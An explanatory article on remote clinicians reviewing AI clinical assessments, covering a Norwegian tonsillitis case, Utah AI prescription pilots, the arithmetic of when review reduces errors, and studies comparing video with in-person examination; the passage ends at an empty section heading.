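# Remote Expert Review of AI Clinical Assessments in Remote Areas

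## How a distant clinician checks an AI assessment

Remote expert review of AI is used where no doctor is nearby. An AI system takes a patient's history or reads an image, and a licensed clinician elsewhere, the remote reviewer, checks its assessment, usually before anyone acts on it. The assessment may be a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, an urgency rating, an image reading or a treatment proposal, and the reviewer can accept, change or reject it. AI diagnosis and telemedicine each have a large literature, but few studies have combined them in a remote area and followed what happened to the patients, so most of what researchers know comes from separate studies of each. Perez, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation into Application of AI and Telemedicine in Rural Communities*, describe the evidence on quality of care as fragmented.

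### A case report from Norway

*Artificial intelligence and health empowerment in rural communities* (Krumsvik and Slettvoll, 2025) describes one case that comes close to the whole arrangement. A 16-year-old boy came home from school with a fever of 39.5 °C, a sore throat and swollen red tonsils. A day later he could take only liquids, and the first free appointment with a general practitioner (GP) was five days away. His family happened to own a good deal of medical equipment, including a finger-stick analyser for C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation. His CRP was 130 mg/L, while a normal value is below 5. His blood pressure, pulse and a mobile heart trace were unremarkable.

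The family typed the history and the readings into o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The answer listed bacterial tonsillitis first and included advice to have the boy assessed in person within 24 hours. Earlier answers had also included a possible peritonsillar abscess, a pocket of pus beside the tonsil, which a doctor would need to rule out. In a patient with a sore throat, signs of such an abscess are red flags, meaning they call for urgent care or further investigation. A physician the family knew examined the boy that evening, found exudate on both tonsils and tender lymph nodes in the neck, and prescribed ten days of penicillin. By Friday his temperature was 37.1 °C and his CRP was 23 mg/L.

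This case involves a single patient, who lived in a city. The five-day wait was real, but the avalanche-prone valley that the family described to o3 was fictitious. Nobody took a throat swab, so the bacterium is only presumed. Krumsvik and Slettvoll acknowledge that a CRP above 100 cannot distinguish a streptococcal infection from another bacterial infection or a developing abscess. The boy's recovery is consistent with the diagnosis but does not prove it. The physician also had the family's data and the o3 analysis when deciding, so the two opinions were not independent.

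The paper is inconsistent about where the physician was. The abstract describes a remote consultation with a physician who confirmed the diagnosis, but later mentions an in-person examination. In the case description, the same physician examines the boy in person. If this fuller account is right, no one reviewed anything remotely. The physician looked into the boy's throat and felt his neck, as o3's answer had recommended, and a patient cut off by a closed road could not have had that examination.

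Krumsvik and Slettvoll propose a network of local health hubs for such a patient. A hub would hold the inexpensive tests and the AI system, and a GP on a video link would validate the AI's advice and prescribe where needed. Krumsvik, Johansen and Slettvoll (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, health empowerment, and the general practitioner scheme*, add the idea of a "health buddy", someone nearby with some health knowledge, such as a nurse, a medical student or a Red Cross volunteer. They present these ideas as concepts, and the risks they name include false reassurance, where a patient who is wrongly told that a condition is harmless may put off care. The case had no hub or video link, so it did not test the hub proposal.

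Norwegian guidance would also make this patient a difficult case for a hub. *Antibiotikaforskrivning ved telefon- eller e-konsultasjon*, from the Norwegian health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), generally advises doctors not to prescribe antibiotics without a clinical examination. This advice covers video consultations and all respiratory infections. The University of Gothenburg's *Digital healthcare consultations not enough for safe assessment of tonsillitis* reaches a similar conclusion about sore throats, because clinicians could not reliably judge tonsils and lymph nodes over video. Access to a video doctor is a smaller obstacle. Norwegian GPs have had to offer digital consultations since 1 April 2026, according to Kragerø kommune's notice *Flere digitale legetjenester*, but the GP decides which problems suit them.

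The order of assessment and testing in a hub also matters. The Norwegian College of General Practice's *Avoid performing CRP and rapid streptococcus tests* (2025) advises against these tests until a doctor has assessed the need for them, because a CRP value alone does not show whether a patient needs treatment and indiscriminate testing increases worry and antibiotic overuse. Practice is looser in Sweden and Denmark, where CRP testing for sore throats is common although guidelines do not support it (Pallon et al., 2024). A hub could address the College's concern by having the doctor see the patient on screen before any tests, but it would still need somebody on site whose hands-on findings the doctor could trust.

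### The steps, and where they can fail

Any such service follows roughly the same steps: data collection, AI assessment, transmission, review, decision and follow-up. Two American projects have published their procedures in detail. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), describes a study at a Boston primary care clinic in which 100 patients typed their complaints to AMIE, a conversational system from Google, up to five days before an urgent care visit. Neither project focuses on a remote region, though Doctronic's proposal gives rural shortages of doctors as one of its reasons.

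The rest of the process depends on data collection. In Utah, the patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine label, and the system compares the details with a national prescription database. It then asks about the drug's effect, side effects, interactions, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. AMIE chooses each question based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. Before it offers an assessment, it summarises the information it has gathered and invites the patient to correct it. This check takes little effort and guards against errors such as a mistyped temperature, which a distant clinician would struggle to catch because it looks just like a correct one.

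The form of an AI assessment affects how easily a reviewer can check it. In the Norwegian case, the o3 model returned a narrative with no calibrated probability. (If a system is calibrated, about 80% of the diagnoses it gives an 80% chance prove right.) Without such a number, a reviewer with a full queue has no simple way to decide which cases deserve the most time.

The record then has to reach the reviewer. In Boston, the treating clinician received both the full transcript and an automatic summary. A summary alone is quicker to read, but the AI selects what goes into it, so the reviewer won't know if it omits a symptom the patient mentioned.

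The clinician compares the assessment with the evidence and decides whether to accept or replace it. Even when the record they receive is perfect, they can make two mistakes. They may accept a wrong assessment, sometimes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Or they may make a false override, replacing a correct AI assessment with a wrong one. The value of review therefore depends on how the errors it removes compare with those it adds.

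A reviewer who is unsure can ask the patient more questions, request a repeat measurement, consult a colleague or insist on an in-person examination. The Utah agreement includes a similar safeguard, automatically sending cases that fall outside guidelines or raise a safety concern to a physician. An in-person examination takes a city patient an afternoon, but for someone in a cut-off valley it may require a helicopter. Because that is so expensive, it is tempting to settle for a doubtful answer.

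The link can also fail. Krumsvik and Slettvoll report that 94.7% of households in Norway's sparsely populated districts can get broadband of at least 100 Mbit/s, not far below the national 99.1%, but that a district may depend on a single line, which an avalanche can cut. They list satellite as the fallback. A service also has to decide in advance whether the system withholds or releases an assessment that nobody has reviewed. Withholding it makes the patient wait, so the people on site need a plan in case the patient gets worse. If the system releases it instead, patients go without review on the days when they are hardest to reach.

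The last step is follow-up, which in the Norwegian case consisted of a second CRP test and a telephone call after a week. Follow-up can catch an error that both the AI and the reviewer missed, and it is the only step that shows who was right.

### Live video, stored records and the helper on site

A reviewer can see and question the patient over a video link (live video review) or study a transmitted record later, without the patient present (store-and-forward review). The record may include notes, a transcript, photographs or traces such as an electrocardiogram.

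With live video, the reviewer can collect new evidence. If the AI never asked whether the boy could open his mouth fully, a question relevant to an abscess, the reviewer can ask it and watch him try. But the reviewer, the patient and a good connection must all be available at the same time. A stored record needs only a brief connection, and one clinician can review many of them in a sitting, at any convenient hour. However, the reviewer has only the evidence already collected and must send the case back if something is missing, which may add hours or days.

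Neither method transmits touch, so the reviewer can learn about tenderness, swelling under the skin and the firmness of an abdomen only from an on-site helper. This is a nurse or health worker who handles the camera and instruments under the reviewer's direction. The helper holds the light to the throat, presses where the reviewer asks and repeats a blood pressure reading that looks odd. How much the reviewer learns therefore depends on the helper's training as well as on the camera. The Boston patients had no helper with them at the computer, which suits history-taking and little else. The Norwegian boy's family took the measurements themselves, with equipment and experience that few households have.

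### Four places to put the review

Services also differ in when the clinician reviews cases and how many they review. These choices determine which errors the clinician can stop before they reach a patient.

The closest form of supervision is watching the AI live with the power to stop it. In Boston, a physician followed every conversation on a video call with screen sharing, out of the patient's sight. The seven physicians who took this role had instructions to interrupt if they had an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused significant distress, if the conversation contained potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. After the chat, the supervisor talked with the patient on the same call and corrected any mistakes. A supervisor can stop a conversation that is becoming dangerous, but cannot screen messages first because the patient sees them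 at the same time. A wrong diagnosis that does not prompt an interruption goes uncorrected until the supervisor talks with the patient, though the patient has had little time to act on it by then.

Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, a result still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Live supervision occupies one physician for the length of each conversation, so it saves no doctors' time in a region that is short of them.

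A second arrangement is approval before release. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of AMIE that interviews the patient but gives no individual medical advice. It writes a structured clinical note, which a physician later opens in a purpose-built interface called the "clinician cockpit". The physician must approve the diagnosis and plan. This is almost purely store-and-forward review, though the study used actors in place of patients. The Utah agreement began the same way, with a physician checking each of the first 250 patients' renewals before it went to the pharmacy. Utah requires two physicians to independently approve each prescription from a Nolla Health acne service, which can start new treatment, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

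A clinician who must approve an AI assessment before it is released can catch any error that a competent reader could recognise from the record, such as a diagnosis that does not fit the symptoms or a drug that interacts badly with another. The clinician will miss errors that are not visible in the record. For example, if the AI never asked about a symptom, the note looks complete to a reviewer who does not notice the omission. Patients also have to wait for approval, and an urgent case can deteriorate in the queue unless it is prioritised.

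Reviewing only selected cases saves most of that labour. After its early phases, the Doctronic system may send a renewal straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews cases that meet a trigger: conflicting information, a newer prescription with a different dose, or signs of a complication from the medicine. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The reviewer can stop errors only in the cases that arrive, so the selection has to catch the cases that contain them. Some triggers are fixed rules. Nolla's system must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. This rule works even when the AI has badly misjudged the skin, provided the patient's answers are true. Other triggers depend on the AI's own assessment of how complicated a case is. These fail when the AI mistakes a complicated case for a simple one, which is when the patient most needs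 a reviewer. The patient's right to ask for a human gives some protection, but a falsely reassured patient has no reason to use it.

The loosest arrangement is to audit a sample of decisions afterwards. Under the Utah agreement, physicians move towards this in two stages. For the next 1,000 patients they review every decision, but only after the renewal has gone out. They then review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. An audit usually comes too late to prevent an error for the patient whose record is reviewed, though a prompt one may allow a correction before harm is done. It mainly protects later patients by exposing recurring faults.

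How quickly an audit finds a fault depends on the share of cases sampled. If auditors draw a random 10% of cases, the probability that the sample includes at least one of the *k* patients affected by a fault is 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>. That gives an even chance after about seven affected patients and a 90% chance after 22. With a 5% sample, the figures are about 14 and 45. These are best cases because they assume that the auditor recognises the fault on sight. In a district with few patients a year, a rare fault could go unseen for a very long time.

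Critics of the Utah pilots object to the move from the strictest of these checks to the loosest. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The month before, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had put their own concerns in writing. Officials replied to the board a day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that they would try to address the concerns. The state has also tightened the rule for leaving the first phase, in which a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions, whereas 250 across all groups used to be enough.

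### Agreement and accuracy

Decisions about when to relax a check usually depend on agreement, the share of cases in which the physician's and the AI's assessments match. Accuracy is the share of cases in which an assessment matches an independent standard of what the patient had, such as a laboratory culture, a biopsy or the course of the illness over the following weeks. Agreement can be high while accuracy is poor if the physician and the AI make the same mistakes.

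Even accuracy can mislead when a condition is uncommon but serious, so researchers measure sensitivity and specificity separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test or clinician correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom they correctly clear. In an invented example, 1,000 people have sore throats and 20 of them have an abscess. An AI system that flags 18 of the 20, and also 98 of the other 980, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. A system that clears everyone is right in 98% of cases but has a sensitivity of zero. If a hurried reviewer approves all 1,000 of that system's assessments, agreement is 100%, yet all 20 people with an abscess are sent home.

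Published figures mix agreement with accuracy. Doctronic supported its proposal to Utah with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81%. This figure measures agreement, not how many of the matching diagnoses were correct. When experts reviewed the mismatches, they judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them, so a mismatch often did not mean the AI was wrong. Brodeur and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy. They took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit and found it on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the first three entries in 75%. Even this standard is not fully independent, because the clinicians who saw the patients had received AMIE's list beforehand, and it may have influenced what they wrote in the chart.

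In Utah, companies running new-treatment pilots, such as Nolla, can apply to move from approval before release to review afterwards once physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of hundreds of cases. The AI must also have missed no "hard stops" (fixed rules that exclude a patient) in those cases. Because the 95% threshold measures agreement, a physician who has stopped reading carefully would help a company reach it. Requiring two independent approvals offers some protection, since both physicians would have to lapse on the same case.

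## When a second check reduces errors: the arithmetic

Whether review removes more errors than it adds depends on three numbers. Suppose that the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, and makes false overrides in a share *f* of the cases where the AI was right. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers AI errors that the reviewer leaves in place, and the second covers errors the reviewer introduces. Review helps only if the sum is smaller than *e*, so *d* must be greater than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

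In an illustrative example, an AI assesses 1,000 patients and gets 10% wrong, and a reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of the correct assessments. The AI makes 100 errors, and the reviewer adds 45 by overriding some of the 900 correct assessments. The reviewer must therefore correct 45 of the AI's errors, a *d* of 45%, to keep the total from rising. Correcting 60 leaves 85 errors, while correcting only 40 leaves 105, more than the AI made alone.

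If a more accurate AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same reviewer increases the total number of errors. Out of 1,000 assessments, the AI gets 20 wrong, and the reviewer wrongly changes 49 of the 980 correct ones. Even if the reviewer corrected all 20 of the AI's errors, 49 errors would remain.

| AI error rate | AI errors | Errors corrected | False overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
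| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 49 | 49 |

At an *f* of 5%, no reviewer can lower the error count once the AI's error rate falls below about 4.8%. At an AI error rate of 2%, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors can wrongly override at most 12 of the 980 correct assessments in every 1,000 before adding more errors than they remove. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of this kind. In the study, 48 physicians and final-year students reviewed the output of a heart-sound AI that was right in 90% of cases, and their answers after review were right in only 81%.

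*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows where *d* and *f* come from when the decision is yes or no. Reviewers correct an AI error when their own judgement is right and they keep it, and they make a false override when their own judgement is wrong and they keep it against the AI's correct advice. In the paper's pooled data from medicine and other fields, people who disagreed with an AI kept their own view in 80% of cases when the AI was wrong and 66% when it was right. A reviewer who behaves this way, is right 85% of the time alone, and errs independently of the AI would have a *d* of 68% (0.85 × 0.80) and an *f* of about 10% (0.15 × 0.66). With an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, 1,000 patients would end up with about 121 errors, which is fewer than the 150 this reviewer would make alone but more than the AI's 100.

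Incentives also affect both numbers. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless after an AI has flagged it as suspicious. Overriding the AI means extra documentation, and liability if the AI is right. A reviewer under that pressure will override less often, which lowers *f* but also *d*.

### Harm and delay

The formula weights all errors equally, although a missed abscess is far worse than an unnecessary trip to a clinic. With an AI error rate of 2%, a reviewer who corrects 12 errors and adds 49 still reduces total harm if the average corrected error would have done more than about four times as much harm as the average false override.

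Breast screening provides real figures for this trade-off. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists read separately. Either could recall a woman for further tests. The second reader found 82 cancers that the first had missed, but also recalled 530 women who had no cancer. If all errors count equally, the second reader added 448 more than they removed. Coolen and colleagues still favour the second reading, even with six or seven false recalls for each extra cancer found. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the invasive cancers that only the second reader found were more often low-grade (59% against 40%), and some of these might never have harmed the woman.

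*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for weighing harm against the cost of review that applies well beyond financial documents. Let *q* be the probability that the AI's answer is correct, *L* the harm an error would do, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the probability of an error after review. Review is worthwhile when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. Suppose *r* is 5% and a review costs one unit. If an error would do 5 units of harm, review is worthwhile only when the AI has less than a 75% chance of being right. If an error would do 100 units, the threshold rises to 94%. A service that sets one confidence threshold for both mild rashes and chest pain will therefore review too many rashes or too few cases of chest pain.

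Delay is part of *c*, and how much it matters depends on the alternative. *Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists* cites evidence that remote review can cut the wait for a dermatologist from 88.6 days to 12.3. This is a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait three months, but it adds a 12-day delay if the alternative is acting at once on a correct AI assessment.

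Correcting one error can also lead to another. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases in stages, giving AI systems only the evidence available at each point. When a system made its first error, they either only told it to reconsider or explained what was wrong, what to do instead and why. Across 150 such errors, the explanation resolved 73.6% and the bare rejection 24.8%. But the system introduced a new, potentially unsafe element within its next two decisions after 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. A reviewer who returns a case to the AI therefore needs to check the whole revised plan, not just the part they corrected.

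### Why a reviewer cannot catch everything

However careful the reviewer is, *d* has a ceiling, because some errors are not visible in the record.

A record can leave out much of what an in-person examination would find. Eid, Elaribi and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals*, report on 201 patients whom a consultant examined in person at a dermatology service in Wales. The consultant found 25 lesions besides those that had prompted the referrals, and 24 of them were skin cancers. These made up about 30% of all the cancers found in the group, and a reviewer with photographs of only the referred lesions would have seen none of them. In *Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists*, the equivalent share was 21.7%. Most of the extra cancers were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely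 spread. The Welsh service sent its higher-risk patients to the in-person clinic, so the share may be lower among other patients.

If a share *m* of the AI's errors comes from missing information, *d* cannot exceed 1 − *m*, apart from lucky guesses. In the earlier example, the reviewer needs a *d* of 45% to break even. If *m* is 30%, the reviewer has to correct 64% of the errors that are visible in the record. If *m* is 60%, *d* cannot exceed 40%, so even a reviewer who reads the record perfectly would not break even.

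A new history taken over live video or a new examination by the on-site helper raises this ceiling. If it exposes half of the hidden errors in the last example, *m* falls to 30% and the ceiling rises to 70%.

If the reviewer forms an independent opinion before seeing the AI's answer, that answer can't influence it, although the opinion adds no evidence when both use the same record. The number of cases both get wrong then limits how far the check can reduce errors. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this number by having clinicians and the AI judge the same cases separately. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 75, the clinician in 95 and both in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7 cases.

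The clinician in this example is right about 60 of the AI's 75 errors, so *d* could reach 80%. But the clinician is wrong about 80 cases that the AI gets right. Always using the clinician's answer would leave 95 errors, while using it only when the AI is wrong would leave 15. The value of review therefore depends mostly on how disagreements are resolved. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second clinician who judges independently.

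Berger and colleagues tested a similar rule on ten datasets, four of them medical. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person broke any tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, it caught fewer of the AI's errors. Accuracy was 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong and 10.4 points higher when it was right. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the gain outweighed the loss. In the model's terms, *d* fell, but *f* fell enough to make up for it. The rule also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and a region short of doctors may not have one available.

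Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch more errors when they work independently. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.1 million screenings in England. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the decision was hidden, fewer women were recalled, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a sensitivity of 83% when the second reader did not know the first reader's decision and 76% when they knew it. In the heart-sound experiment, giving an opinion before seeing the AI's answer brought no overall improvement.

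### Every case or selected cases

Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that clinicians shouldn't review everything, because errors become rare as an AI improves and people struggle to watch for rare errors for more than 30 minutes. They describe an AI coach that clients of Grow Therapy, an American company, use between therapy sessions. One language model monitors the coach's conversations for signs of danger and can pause them and alert the client's therapist. Another scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians read a selection that favours safety events and low scores, plus a random sample of unflagged conversations. The coach had held 352,649 conversations under this system.

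AHRQ, the American agency for healthcare quality, likewise warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs. The 30-minute limit, though, comes from wartime radar work and from laboratory tests in which air force observers watched a clock hand for an occasional double jump. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for the same decline in 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women, fewer than 1% of whom had a cancer that screening detected. The experts' detection rate did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, and they raised fewer false alarms as they went on. This weakens the claim that long sessions and rare targets alone make experts miss things. However, the experts chose their own breaks and were reading images rather than checking a machine's answers, so the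 study does not rule out complacency towards a reliable AI.

The error model gives a better reason for selecting cases. Suppose again that the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and that a selection rule picks out 100 cases containing 12 of them. The error rate among the selected cases is 12%, so for a reviewer with an *f* of 5%, the break-even *d* drops to about 37%. If that reviewer has a *d* of 60%, they would correct about 7 errors and add about 4, leaving 17 in all. If the same reviewer checked all 1,000 cases, 57 errors would remain.

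But nobody checks the other 8 errors, which may be the ones the AI was most confident about. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that sent 27.7% of its cases for review. Those cases included about 861 of its 1,425 errors. The system accepted the other 564 without review, so even a perfect reviewer could have corrected only 60% of the errors.

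Confidence scores are a poor guide to the most dangerous errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that almost every model tested was as confident in dangerous wrong answers as in correct ones. Missing information, which already limits the reviewer, can also undermine the selection rule. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), models often stayed confident after the researchers removed the correct answer option. Nazzal (2026), however, found in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* that one model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, although its errors clustered in cases with conflicting evidence, where it remained too confident.

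Scult and colleagues do not report the share of conversations flagged or the number of poor ones in the random sample, so their results do not settle how many poor conversations the software missed. Clinicians confirmed flagged conversations as poor about four times as often as unflagged ones. At that ratio, the software would have caught only about 17% of the poor conversations if it flagged 5% of all conversations, and half if it flagged 20%. Three of the five researchers are employees of Grow Therapy, and the other two advise or work with the company. The coach is barred from diagnosing or recommending medication, so its record provides little evidence about the risk of leaving a diagnosis unreviewed.

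Reviewing some unflagged cases reduces the danger. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food-aid payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review of the other cases raised that number to 25. Even perfect flagging missed the types of error that the AI could not detect. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a way to keep the share of unaudited errors below a chosen limit, although those errors could still include the most harmful ones.

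A selection rule can also decide how much review a case gets, rather than whether it gets any. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, in which two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest AI score and one radiologist read each of the rest. This found 29% more cancers than standard double reading. The single reader was an important safeguard, because in a separate group of women the same version of the AI gave its top score to only 45% of the cancers that came to light between screening rounds. A remote clinic could similarly have a clinician read every record briefly and keep live video for the selected patients.

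## Studies comparing video examination with examination in person

Live video helps a reviewer only if the camera and microphone pick up the signs that matter. Researchers use a paired design to find out which signs they pick up. A clinician examines a patient by video and records a diagnosis or a list of findings. The same clinician or another one then examines the patient in person, and the researchers compare the two records. They usually treat the in-person examination as the standard, which lets them calculate the sensitivity and specificity of video for a particular sign. This standard is imperfect because two doctors who examine the same patient in person sometimes disagree.

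These studies show how much of the patient a reviewer can see, and therefore which of an AI's errors a reviewer could catch. They do not show how often a reviewer would correct an AI or wrongly override it, because the clinicians had no AI assessment to check. Research on AI in remote consultations is a separate literature. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) found six eligible studies up to August 2026, none of which paired a video examination with one in person. In simulated consultations, researchers have tested AI that conducts the video examination itself.

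### A rural clinic in Catalonia

The paired study closest to a remote review service is *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model* (Castillo-Rodenas, Solanas Bacardit and colleagues, 2026), conducted in Cardona, a rural area of Catalonia with about 5,000 residents. Between June 2023 and January 2025, the study enrolled 200 children up to the age of 14 who needed care within 48 hours, excluding emergencies and problems that a nurse could manage alone. A paediatrician on a video call directed a nurse, who stayed with the child and used a digital camera, a video otoscope (a small camera for looking into the ear) and a digital stethoscope. After recording a diagnosis, the same paediatrician examined the child in person.

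Video was enough in 129 cases (64.5%). In the other 71, the most common obstacle was the need for a hands-on examination (27 cases). The paediatrician had trouble interpreting the stethoscope sounds in 18 cases, and could not see well enough through the camera in 12 and through the otoscope in 10. Five children needed urgent care and two did not cooperate. Some children had more than one of these problems.

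Whether video was enough depended heavily on the type of complaint. It was enough for all 7 eye complaints, 20 of 23 skin complaints and 45 of 57 ear, nose and throat complaints, but for only 4 of 13 injuries and 1 of 11 stomach or bowel complaints. The child's age had no clear effect.

Castillo-Rodenas and colleagues compared video and in-person diagnoses in 165 children and found that they differed in 36 (21.8%). They attributed ten of these differences to the need for a full physical examination, mostly of muscles and joints or the abdomen. Among the other 26 children, the video diagnosis missed or underestimated an illness in 23 and overstated one in 5 (two children had errors of both kinds). The missed illnesses included six cases of bronchospasm (a narrowing of the airways that causes wheezing), three middle-ear infections, a streptococcal throat infection and a case of scarlet fever.

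The paediatrician identified by video 26 of the 38 children who had respiratory disease according to the in-person examination, a sensitivity of 0.68. The paediatrician made ten fewer respiratory diagnoses by video than in person, and ten more ear, nose and throat diagnoses. This suggests that the paediatrician mistook some chest illnesses for colds or sore throats on video, an error that risks false reassurance.

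### Testing the Catalan figures

The study's headline figures look better than these results. One reason is that it counted a visit as "feasible" only if the diagnosis was correct, so all 129 feasible visits agree with the in-person diagnosis by definition. A distant reviewer cannot apply that test without an in-person examination to consult. The reviewer needs to know how often a video visit that seems adequate leads to a wrong diagnosis, but the paper does not report how many of the 36 differences the paediatrician suspected during the call. Children whose diagnosis the paediatrician doubted could have gone to a clinic, but any others would have gone home with the wrong diagnosis.

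The paper is also inconsistent about 35 children. The text excludes them from the comparison for insufficient data, while a table counts the same number as correct. Agreement is 78.2% without them, 82% if they all count as matches and 64.5% if none do.

The mean diagnostic accuracy of 0.99 is the most misleading figure. It is an average across all conditions, and the accuracy for each condition includes every child correctly found not to have it. Video examination can therefore miss every case of a rare condition and still score highly, like the system in the earlier sore-throat example that cleared everyone. For respiratory disease, accuracy was 0.93 even though video examination missed almost a third of the children who had it.

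Grouping diagnoses by organ system hides further errors, because a video diagnosis in the right organ system apparently counted as correct even when the specific illness was wrong. Sensitivity for stomach and bowel disease was 1.00, but three children with such problems received a different diagnosis when the paediatrician examined them in person.

Kappa is a stricter measure, because it discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance,

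κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Cardona it was 0.36, which researchers conventionally call fair. Kappa can understate agreement when a few categories dominate, so Castillo-Rodenas and colleagues also calculated Gwet's AC1, which was 0.67.

Having one paediatrician do both examinations removes differences of opinion between doctors, so the mismatches more directly reflect the effect of the video link. But the paediatrician knew the first diagnosis during the second examination and may have been inclined to confirm it, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher than 21.8%.

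The order of the examinations also affects the timings. Video visits averaged 7.13 minutes and in-person visits 3.96, but the paediatrician already knew the child's history by the in-person visit, which would probably have taken longer on its own. The video visit also occupied a nurse throughout, which adds to its cost.

Ninety-five percent of families rated the arrangement good or very good, but the paediatricians, who had to make the diagnosis, rated the quality as poor or very poor in 46 of 107 responses. The nurses did so in 4 of 47.

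### High agreement, missed signs

A larger study from Brazil used different doctors for the two examinations. *Assessment of Pediatric Telemedicine Using Remote Physical Examinations* (Wagner, Lima and colleagues, 2023) reports on 690 children with non-urgent symptoms, recruited at two children's hospitals. A first-year paediatric resident held a device that combines a camera, otoscope, stethoscope and thermometer, while a paediatrician in another room directed the examination. Another paediatrician then examined the child in person. Both paediatricians filled in the same form, and the study compares the individual signs they recorded rather than diagnoses.

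The two paediatricians agreed about abnormal lung sounds, such as crackles and wheezes, in 91% of children, but sensitivity was only 37%. The published percentages imply that each doctor heard abnormal sounds in about 46 of 628 children, but that both heard them in only about 17. Recording every child as normal would have given 93% agreement with the in-person examination.

The gap was similar for rash, with 94% agreement but 58% sensitivity. Sensitivity was higher when Wagner and colleagues looked only at children with a skin-related diagnosis, so the remote doctor was better at finding a rash when it was the reason for the visit.

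Part of the shortfall would occur even without the video link, because lung sounds can change when a child coughs and doctors differ over faint ones. Sensitivity for bowel sounds was only 8.8%, and Wagner and colleagues note that this part of the examination can be highly subjective. The study did not include a second in-person examination of each child, so it cannot separate the effect of distance from ordinary disagreement between doctors.

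Wagner and colleagues conclude that telemedicine may be an alternative to in-person examination in specific contexts. Their figures are still a reason not to rely on a normal remote finding alone when the question is serious. If an AI suspects pneumonia from the history and the reviewer hears clear lungs remotely, the clear lungs are weak evidence for overriding the AI. An abnormal finding is not conclusive either, because most of the children with abnormal lung sounds on remote examination had normal ones in person.

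### Mayo Clinic and rural India

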